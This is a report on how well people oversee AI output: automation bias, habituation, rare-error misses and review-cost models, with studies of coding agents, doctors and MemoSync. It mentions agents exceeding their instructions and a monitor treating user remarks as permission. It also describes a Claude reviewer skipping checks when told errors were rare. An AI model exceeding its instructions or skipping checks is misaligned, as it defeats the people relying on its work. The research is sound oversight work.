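A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, even though the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79 per cent of the cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

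Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence of whether participants had fixed the hidden defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which fits with stopping to read and think. A system that judged a reviewer's effort by clicks and keystrokes would miss that kind of checking.

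### Doctors checking AI-drafted replies

Reviewing a draft reply to a patient is closer to the manager's task than programming is, because the reviewer reads ordinary text and has to notice anything false or missing. In a 2025 test, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it to a fictitious patient.

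In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty AI-written drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90 per cent of the participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 per cent agreed that they were safe to use.

The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Since 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct each error, several must have edited a draft and left the error in it. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the draft. The manager might improve the wording of a proposed refund rule without considering whether it should cover full-price coats.

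This was a simulation with few doctors and only four errors, and it doesn't show how many mistakes the same doctors would make if they wrote the replies themselves. Doctors may also take more care with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used AI drafts fairly little and nearly always needed to edit them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. Neither finding shows how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes, because a doctor can edit a draft heavily, or write notes in their own words, and still repeat a mistake.

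### Deferring to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes for clinical work. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The manager would make an error of commission if she approved "14 days for all purchases" when she meant only sale items, and an error of omission if she overlooked the reply template because the assistant hadn't flagged it.

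*Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
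|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the difference between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Studies that include unaided judgements can separate these effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than unaided ones.

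The harm doesn't always appear. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and did not significantly change it where the model was wrong. Even so, participants adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time.

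*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also notes that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check. The manager should therefore probably catch a mistake in the refund rule, because she can compare the proposal with what she meant. She is more likely to miss one when the assistant proposes a new end date for a supplier's contract, because checking it means finding and reading the contract.

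### Getting used to the question

The radiologists deferred to suggestions they had seen only a few dozen times. A person who answers the same kind of request all day may also stop taking in the details. This is *habituation*, a weakening response to something repeated.

Anthropic tested whether people check what they approve. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

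The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like habituation, but some of it may reflect which testers reached the fiftieth request. People who click through quickly get there sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command's timing was random. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automatic check.

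That check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. These included 800 that the testers approved, while the testers rejected six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone.

A shop can't simply copy this solution, because a dangerous command can be recognized from its text, while "refunds within 14 days" looks harmless whether or not the manager meant it. Anthropic's earlier article reports that the automatic check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic also concedes that switching to the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

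*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers over seven months in 2025 as they reviewed *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes, or only comment. The data cover 11,429 reviews on public projects.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
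| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

On the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents were also not submitting smaller changes, which would have been easier to approve.

Reviewers may instead have approved more because the agents improved. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They argue that habituation fits the data best because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. That inference is shaky because comments mostly record problems that reviewers found, and better code has fewer problems to find. The study is good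 evidence that approval rises with experience, but it can't show whether reviewers caught a smaller share of the problems.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the reviewers' earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one. Yu and colleagues think the requests were waiting in a longer queue, so the delay is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

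In medicine, repeated prompts more often lead people to dismiss them than to approve them. Dismissing an alert is called *overriding* it, and hospitals can count overrides as easily as companies can count approvals. In the 2012 trial of problem-list software, clinicians accepted fewer than half of the alerts, but an override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate. Habituation probably leads people to press whichever button lets them get on with their work. The manager may end up dismissing every conflict warning and approving every drafted change, which would cause different kinds of harm.

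### Missing what is rare

Even an alert reviewer who doesn't trust the machine may miss errors because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. They were also quicker to decide that an image contained no tool when tools were rare. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect*.

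The effect can depend on how rare each item is. In a baggage-search game, players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a manager who has learned to look for wrong prices might still miss the one proposal in a thousand that drops an exception.

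Some of these misses happen because people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times start to press the button too early. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses fell sharply when people could correct an answer. Giving managers a brief chance to take back an approval would therefore be worthwhile, though it can't help with errors they never noticed.

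The clearest test that doesn't involve searching a cluttered picture is in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). Students saw one white blood cell at a time and judged whether it was cancerous. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the 10 per cent rate in advance.

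Taking a majority vote among seven students made this worse. If one person is right with probability p, a majority of three independent people is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. A shop that asked three equally inattentive people to approve each change could catch fewer errors than one of them would alone, if it went by the majority. It would do better to stop a change whenever any one of them objected, at the price of more false alarms.

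### What happens as the proposals improve

If the prevalence effect applies to proposals, an assistant's remaining errors become harder to catch as it improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to limit AI output in high-risk fields, argues on these grounds that verification can cost more when output becomes very accurate. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who calculate that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. The remaining errors may be subtler as well as rarer. For example, an assistant that no longer misreads numbers could still leave out the words "sale items".

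When fewer proposals are wrong, a reviewer can miss a larger share of the errors and still let fewer into the store. If Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates held for 1,000 proposals, the reviewer would miss 35 errors when 500 proposals were wrong and 3 when 10 were wrong. Each error would be over four times as likely to get through in the second case. But the total damage can grow if the number of proposals grows faster than their quality. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to a licensing agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half.

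It is uncertain whether the miss rates hold for written proposals. The prevalence effect is well established for letters on a screen, luggage, medical images and road hazards, which people judge by eye. The studies of doctors' replies and coding agents did not vary the share of wrong drafts, so they can't show whether people miss more errors when errors are rare. They do show that catch rates can be low even when errors are not rare. Four in 18 of the doctors' drafts were faulty, as was about half of the code that initially passed the automatic checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

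Handing the review to another AI system might not remove the problem. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a Claude model review AI-drafted financial statements and varied the error rate it was told to expect. The model checked more as that rate rose, but in almost every review it checked either nothing or everything. It checked nothing when the stated rate was low enough, and switched to checking everything near the point where checking became worthwhile. The study covers one model and doesn't test people.

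### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Planted errors can improve a reviewer's catch rate as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 per cent of the displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers and immediate feedback, most of them containing a T, helped students find more of the rare Ts in the other 250, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports similarly project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their work.

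The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os, finding more planted targets of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. If the shop planted absurd errors such as "refunds within 300 days", the manager would get better at spotting absurd numbers. To help her with the refund conflict, the planted proposals would have to include plausible rules with an exception missing.

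Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed, including forcing people to wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that using planted cases did not lead to more detected cancers than having two people screen each image.

Reviewers may also need frequent reminders to check. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the results suggest that people's caution after a visible failure fades quickly.

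### Who takes the blame

Suppose the manager approves "14 days for all purchases" along with 20 other changes, and the shop then wrongly refuses to take back a customer's coat. The log shows the manager's name, the date and the word "approved". The owner will probably blame her, although the assistant misread her email and the software gave her only a few seconds to notice the mistake.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame and so protects the system, even though they had little control over what it did. Ben Green argued in 2022 that when governments require officials to oversee algorithms but the officials can't do the checking, the policy creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility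 for a flawed system.

On this view, a nominal approval step can be worse than none. The developer can say that the manager approved the change, while the manager can assume that the software would have warned her of any problem. If there were no approval step, the shop would know that nobody had checked the change, and might test the assistant more thoroughly or keep it away from refund rules.

Defenders of review can reply that even a low catch rate prevents some errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight (2024)* describes the research on human oversight as mixed and points to cases in which operators caught errors made by automated systems. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28 defects that would otherwise have remained. If the manager catches even one in three wrong refund rules, some customers will avoid being wrongly refused a refund.

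An approval also leaves a record, which helps staff find and reverse a bad change later. This is a weaker reason to ask for approval, because a system that updates automatically can keep the same log. Approval adds only a record that a person agreed, which means little if they had no real chance to disagree.

So whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on what she was shown. If the proposal quoted her email, included a warning that "14 days" might mean only sale items, and let her put off the decision, she can reasonably answer for her choice. If it had only an "approve" button among 20 others, whoever designed the queue is mostly at fault. The log should keep the proposal exactly as she saw it, including any warning and the options she had, so the owner can tell which happened.

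## What review costs and when a question is worth asking

A proposal that quotes the manager's email and explains what is unclear takes longer to read than a bare "approve" button. The extra time is worthwhile only if it prevents enough wrong changes, and some changes matter too little to ask about at all. A designer therefore has to weigh the time each question takes against the damage it is likely to prevent.

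### How MemoSync asks for approval

*MemoSync* tested approval of memory changes with far more people than the SemanticCommit study did. It first interviewed 12 programmers who used AI coding agents. Eleven said they rarely looked at what their agent had stored, and one who opened his agent's memory during the interview found more than a thousand lines. All 12 wanted the agent to ask before it saved anything.

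The paper explains the resulting design through a programmer called Ben, who is adding a new payment service, Stripe, to an online shop. Before the coding agent starts work, MemoSync takes him through up to three reviews and skips any that would be empty:

- New entries drawn from the conversation. Ben accepts "All amounts in this project settle in USD" and chooses whether it applies to this session, this project or all his work.
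- Entries from his other projects that might help. MemoSync finds a rule in an older billing project, rewrites it for the shop, and shows him the original, a general version and the rewritten one.
- Existing entries that conflict, repeat each other or look out of date. Ben keeps a rule that the shop stores prices as whole cents, and retires one that calls for decimal dollars.

MemoSync then lists the entries it plans to give the agent for this task, with the expected use of each, and Ben can add or remove some. The agent cites entries as it applies them, and Ben can stop it if it misapplies one. Afterwards, a separate copy of the conversation checks whether the agent followed each entry. In the example, the agent charges a test order as 12.5 instead of 1250 cents, and this check reports the broken rule even though Ben was not watching.

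### The trial with 132 people

The researchers recruited people online who had used AI coding assistants, and analysed results from 132 of them. Each person used one of three versions of the same agent, with 44 people per version. One version saved and updated memories automatically. In the second, the person and the agent shared a plain text file of notes. The third was MemoSync. Everyone built parts of an apartment-rental site and a car-rental site over four sessions, so notes from the first site could help with the second.

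| | Automatic memory | Shared text file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, as a share of the maximum | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Times each person looked at the memory or its use | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Times each person approved or changed something | Under 1 | Under 1 | 25.3 |
| How closely stored text matched what the person wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |

MemoSync users scored significantly higher than both other groups. They performed about 95 review actions each, but the researchers detected no difference in workload, usability or time on task. SemanticCommit's 12 users had not reported a heavier workload either, but the MemoSync trial was large enough for the researchers to rule out a medium or larger difference in workload. They didn't run that test for time, so reviewing may still have made the tasks take longer.

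The researchers suggest that the work felt light because MemoSync showed users each change, so they didn't have to remember to look for it. Even with its extra model calls, MemoSync used 30 per cent fewer tokens than automatic memory, perhaps because it gave the agent only the entries chosen for each task.

It is harder to tell what raised the scores, because MemoSync combined approval with the lists of selected entries, the citations, the stop button and the final check, and the trial did not test any of them separately. MemoSync users were already ahead in the first session, when there was little stored memory for a review to protect. The researchers attribute this early lead to the way MemoSync picked out relevant details. Reading the proposals may also have prompted people to explain their requirements more fully, which would help even if every proposal were right.

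The comparison with automatic memory also has a weakness, because MemoSync may have beaten a poor version of it. That version could hold only 50 entries and did not let people edit them individually. The same agent had scored about 50 per cent when it worked alone with no memory, slightly higher than people scored with automatic memory, although the researchers did not test that difference.

People rated for themselves how closely the stored text matched their wishes, and they may rate an entry more kindly after approving it. When the researchers also counted whether each entry applied to the right session or project, MemoSync's lead over automatic memory was no longer statistically significant. The researchers think the two websites were so similar that carrying everything over did little harm.

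The trial also did not measure how often people caught wrong proposals. Nobody planted any, so the 25 approvals and changes per person could include careful decisions, reflexive clicks or both.

### A week of ordinary use

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One could hardly review his notes file of more than 2,000 lines in full, and found it easier to deal with changes as they came up. Another left the agent working while he wrote a paper, and found on his return that the final check had flagged an ignored instruction. He said he would have missed it with his previous tools. Six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches as the week went on.

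The developers liked having a say but wanted fewer confirmations of things they had already made clear. One felt that MemoSync should save his naming style preference once he had stated it. Two wanted it to carry out simple instructions without making them confirm the list of entries again. A fourth wanted it to fix an error its own check had found instead of reporting it and waiting for permission.

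These complaints came within a week, from people who had volunteered to try a tool built around review. In the two-hour trial, people had reported no extra workload. A small effort can seem trivial in one sitting but become tiresome when the same question keeps coming up.

### When software should act, ask or wait

Designers faced this problem long before assistants had memory. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open her calendar and fill in the details, ask whether she wanted it to do so, or do nothing.

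Horvitz treats the choice as a comparison of expected values. The designer gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the program weights these values by the probability that the user wants the service. The values below are made up for illustration:

| | She wants to schedule | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar opened, the expected value is p for opening it, 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) for asking, and 0.4p + (1 − p) for doing nothing. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 29 per cent, ask when p is between 29 and 89 per cent, and open the calendar when p is above 89 per cent.

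The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted question might be worth only 0.6, and the range in which the program should ask shrinks to between 44 and 86 per cent. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds. It also waited longer to offer help with long emails, because people reading them took longer to want it.

Horvitz adds that a program that is uncertain can do less and still be useful. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user pick. The shop's assistant does something similar when it tells a customer that he has "at least 14 days".

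### When asking beats writing automatically

A LookOut user knew whether she wanted a meeting, so her answer was probably right. But a person who approves a change to a knowledge store may be wrong because she doesn't know the fact or doesn't read the proposal. The rule below extends Horvitz's approach to allow for such mistakes. The extension is this report's own simple model, not an experimental finding.

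| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a proposed change is right | 0.95 |
| L | Cost of a wrong entry | 20 minutes |
| c | Cost of reviewing one proposal | 0.5 minutes |
| d | Catch rate | 0.8 or 0.4 |
| f | Share of right changes that the reviewer refuses | 0 |
| M | Cost of losing a right change | Not needed when f is 0 |

If the system writes every change automatically, wrong entries cost an average of (1 − p)L per change. If it asks, the reviewer spends c on every proposal, still lets through a share 1 − d of the wrong ones, and loses some of the right ones. The average cost is then

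c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L + pfM

Asking is cheaper than writing automatically when

(1 − p)dL > c + pfM

The left side is the damage the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the time she spends plus the value of the good changes she rejects.

In the example, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of wrong changes prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes of damage per proposal, which is more than the half minute it costs her. At a catch rate of 40 per cent, she prevents only 0.4 minutes, so the shop would do better not to ask. The difference is easier to see over 100 proposals, five of them wrong:

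| | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Wrong changes stopped | 4 | 2 |
| Damage prevented | 80 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Result | 30 minutes saved | 10 minutes lost |

The break-even catch rate is 50 per cent. The doctors who missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts would not have reached it, although a wrong message to a patient can do far more harm than the loss of 20 minutes.

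A reviewer who refuses good changes can waste as much of the shop's time as one who lets bad changes through. Suppose each right change refused loses ten minutes, because somebody later has to find the fact again. Even if the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong changes, asking stops being worthwhile once they refuse just over 3 per cent of the right ones.

There is also less reason to ask when proposals are more accurate. If 98 per cent of changes are right, wrong entries waste an average of 0.4 minutes per change, so a half-minute review would take more time than it saved even if the reviewer caught every error.

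The model treats the catch rate as fixed, but asking more often may lower it, since people tend to check less carefully as requests pile up and errors become rare. Suppose the assistant asks the manager about 20 doubtful changes, four of them wrong, and she catches 80 per cent of the errors, or about three. If it also asks about 80 routine changes, one of them wrong, and her catch rate drops to 40 per cent, she catches only two of the five, so about one more error gets through than if it had asked only about the doubtful changes. Besides taking half a minute to answer, a question can therefore leave her with less attention for the next one.

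A shop would have to estimate these numbers. It can time reviews and measure the catch rate by planting errors. For p, it should use the past accuracy of similar changes rather than the model's stated confidence, which is often unreliable. L is the hardest to estimate because it includes harm to people outside the shop. A review takes the manager's time, but a wrongly refused refund costs the customer money, so a shop that counted only its own time would ask the manager too seldom.

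### Making people slow down

A designer can also try to raise the catch rate by adding friction. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and making doctors consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Each person saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals because the AI failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates.

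Some participants saw the advice and an explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs made others click a button to see the advice, choose an answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how people did at identifying the ingredient when the advice was wrong:

| | Followed the wrong advice | Chose the right ingredient |
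|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | No advice to follow | 49% |

The forcing designs helped, but people who used them still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI. Nearly half of them followed the wrong advice.

Across all meals, with right and wrong advice combined, the forcing designs made no significant difference. People identified the right ingredient for 57 per cent of meals with the designs and 56 per cent without. They did much better with the designs when the advice was wrong, so these averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, although Buçinca and colleagues do not report a test of this. The designs may therefore have raised both d and f in the rule. If so, they would suit changes for which a wrong entry does much more harm than the loss of a right one.

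The researchers also report that people liked the more effective designs less, but the evidence is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than simple advice, but their ratings of trust and of how much they would like to use the system did not differ significantly between the two. The claim rests mainly on correlations, in which people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. That could also happen if trusting people check advice less, whichever design they use.

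The benefit varied from person to person. When the advice was wrong, success at finding the best complete replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among people who enjoy it less, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved at the easier task of spotting the ingredient to remove. A shop therefore can't assume that a delay that makes one manager think will do the same for another.

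*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested a different kind of obstacle. People answered questions on several topics and could consult a language model. For some topics, they could reach the model only by clicking an extra button, which reminded them how their expertise compared with the model's. They consulted the model less often on those topics, and their accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that some of the consultations were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the obstacle improved anyone's answers.

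Their clicking also changed a lot on topics that had no obstacle. Similarly, an extra step for refund rules could change how the manager treats proposals about opening hours, for better or worse, so a shop that adds a step for one topic needs to watch the others too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, which applies forcing to the plans that AI writing tools draft, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort, reduce trust and make people perform worse.

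The decision rule gives a rough limit on how much friction is worth adding. In the earlier example, wrong changes waste an average of one minute per proposal. Doubling the catch rate from 40 to 80 per cent would therefore save 24 seconds. A 30-second wait that achieved this would still lose time overall, unless the manager did something useful while she waited. But 30 seconds would be a trivial delay for a refund rule that could mislead customers for months.

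Having the manager answer a question before she sees the draft seems the most promising of these designs for the email. The assistant could ask, "Which purchases does 14 days apply to?" A manager who was thinking of sale items would probably say so. If she instead saw a finished draft reading "14 days for all purchases", she might approve it because the number was right. Asking first works only when she can answer from her own knowledge. If the assistant asked when a supplier's contract ends, she would have to look it up or guess.

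### When proposals outnumber reviewers

Friction matters only if a reviewer reaches the proposal. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) describes a project in which reviewers reached hardly any of the proposals. Google had decided to close Freebase, its public database of facts, and offered the contents to Wikidata, a similar database that volunteers maintain.

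Wikidata volunteers decided that Freebase was not accurate enough to import directly. For example, it listed Boston as a person and gave a small French city a country code. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues also feared that suddenly adding so much data would overwhelm the people who had to maintain it and weaken their sense that the database was theirs. They built the Primary Sources Tool, which showed each proposed statement on the relevant Wikidata page with buttons to approve or reject it.

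By January 2016 the tool held more than 14 million statements. Just over a hundred people had used it, and they had made about 90,000 decisions to approve or reject something. That is one decision for every 150 or so statements, and some decisions concerned only the source attached to a statement. At ten seconds each, reviewing 14 million statements would take one person about 19 years of full-time work. These figures come from early in the project and don't show how it ended, but a hundred volunteers could not have reviewed that many statements at any reasonable speed.

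The review step kept both errors like the Boston entry and correct facts out of Wikidata until somebody approved them. An unread proposal has the same effect as a refused one, so a long queue pushes f towards 1 however fair the reviewers are. Suppose 95 per cent of a shop's proposals are right, each right one is worth five minutes, and 99 per cent go unread. The shop then loses an average of 4.7 minutes per proposal, compared with one minute in the earlier example, where everything was written automatically.

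That comparison would not be enough to decide the question for Wikidata, where a wrong entry also uses up volunteers' time and goodwill. But it shows that a developer can't make a store safe simply by sending every change to a review queue. Somebody has to compare the expected number of proposals with the hours reviewers have.

Pellissier Tanon and colleagues reduced the review work in two ways. Software removed duplicates, facts that Wikidata already had, and sources from unsuitable websites before anyone saw them. The team also had a set of facts that people had already checked for Freebase, about 250,000 of them new to Wikidata, and began uploading simple ones, such as birth dates, by program, without a second review. A shop could likewise skip a second review of a supplier's price list that its accountant has already approved.

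### Ways to ask fewer questions

The rule suggests several ways to save a reviewer's attention, though each can fail. Each either reduces the effort of review or reserves review for changes where it prevents more damage.

**Whether to ask should depend on the stakes and reversibility of the change.** The cost of a wrong entry varies far more than the cost of a question. The table applies this rule to three changes at the shop. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that review catches 80 per cent of wrong changes and refuses no correct ones.

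| Change | Chance it is right | Cost if wrong | Damage prevented by asking | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's new phone number | 98% | 10 minutes | 0.16 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| New wording for a greeting | 95% | 5 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| A 14-day refund period for everything | 60% | 2 hours | 38 minutes | 1 minute |

The assistant should ask only about the refund period. An undo button makes a wrong entry easier to fix, which is another reason not to ask about the other two. Nobody can recall an email to customers, so the assistant should still ask before it sends one.

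The weakness is that the system has to recognize high stakes. Changing "30" to "14" is a tiny edit, and a model that judged importance by the amount of text changed would accept it without asking. MemoSync reports that its language models asked for confirmation even of simple instructions, and describes judging the severity of a change as unfinished work. A fixed list, such as "always ask about refunds, prices and allergies", is more predictable but misses anything its author did not think of.

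**An assistant should group related changes.** The manager's email affects the refund rule, the reply template and perhaps a notice on the website. If she reviewed each separately, she would have to answer the same question each time. The assistant can instead ask once which purchases she meant and redraft everything from her answer.

But a group is more likely than a single change to contain an error. If each of five changes has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 77 per cent. With only an "approve all" button, the manager has to accept the bad change or reject the good ones, so she needs to be able to open the group and refuse one item. The assistant should also group changes only when they depend on the same decision. A new phone number and a refund rule may arrive in the same email, but they are unrelated, and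 the manager might miss the rule if they are grouped.

The shop could let the assistant write routine changes automatically and have the manager check a sample, such as 30 of the 300 made in a month. If most of the errors she finds involve prices, she can have the assistant ask about prices. The sample also gives the shop a better estimate of p for each kind of change.

Sampling leaves most individual errors in place. If 15 of the 300 changes are wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain one or two of them on average, and the rest will stay in the store. About one sample in five will contain none. The manager may also miss errors that are in the sample. Sampling therefore suits changes that do little harm individually, but it is a poor way to protect customers from one disastrous rule.

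**The assistant can hold its question until an answer depends on the entry.** This saves the manager time because some conflicts never affect an answer. If only one conflict in five matters and each question takes half a minute, she spends an average of six seconds per conflict. She may also take more care over a question when a real customer depends on it.

The customer then has to wait for her, and if she is on holiday, nobody may be able to answer. She could have explained "14 days" immediately on the day she wrote it, but three months later she may have forgotten what she meant and might have to reconstruct it from old emails. As a compromise, an assistant could ask early when only one person knows the answer and her memory will fade, and wait when the answer is in a document that will still be there. It could still choose a convenient moment for the early question, as LookOut did.

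**An assistant shouldn't ask again about what the user has already said.** The developers who tested MemoSync wanted this. If the manager tells the assistant, "Use 14 days for sale items and keep 30 for everything else," it doesn't need to ask whether to save that rule, because she has already stated the rule, its scope and her wish to apply it. A notice with an undo button would be enough, and would let her correct the assistant if it had misunderstood.

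It is hard to decide what she has already said. In her original email, she gave the period but didn't specify which purchases it covered, so an assistant that skipped the question because she had already given the period would make the mistake that review is meant to prevent. Current models are also poor at distinguishing a proposal that a user accepted from one she ignored. The assistant should skip a confirmation only if it can quote her words for every part of the change, including its scope. It should also check that she wrote those words, since an email from a stranger can be just as explicit.

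Even a quoted instruction can go out of date. If she said in June to apply a 14-day return window to sale items and the sale ended in August, the assistant can still quote her, but she may no longer want the rule. The assistant would do better to ask her once whether the rule should end with the sale than to ask her to confirm it at every return.
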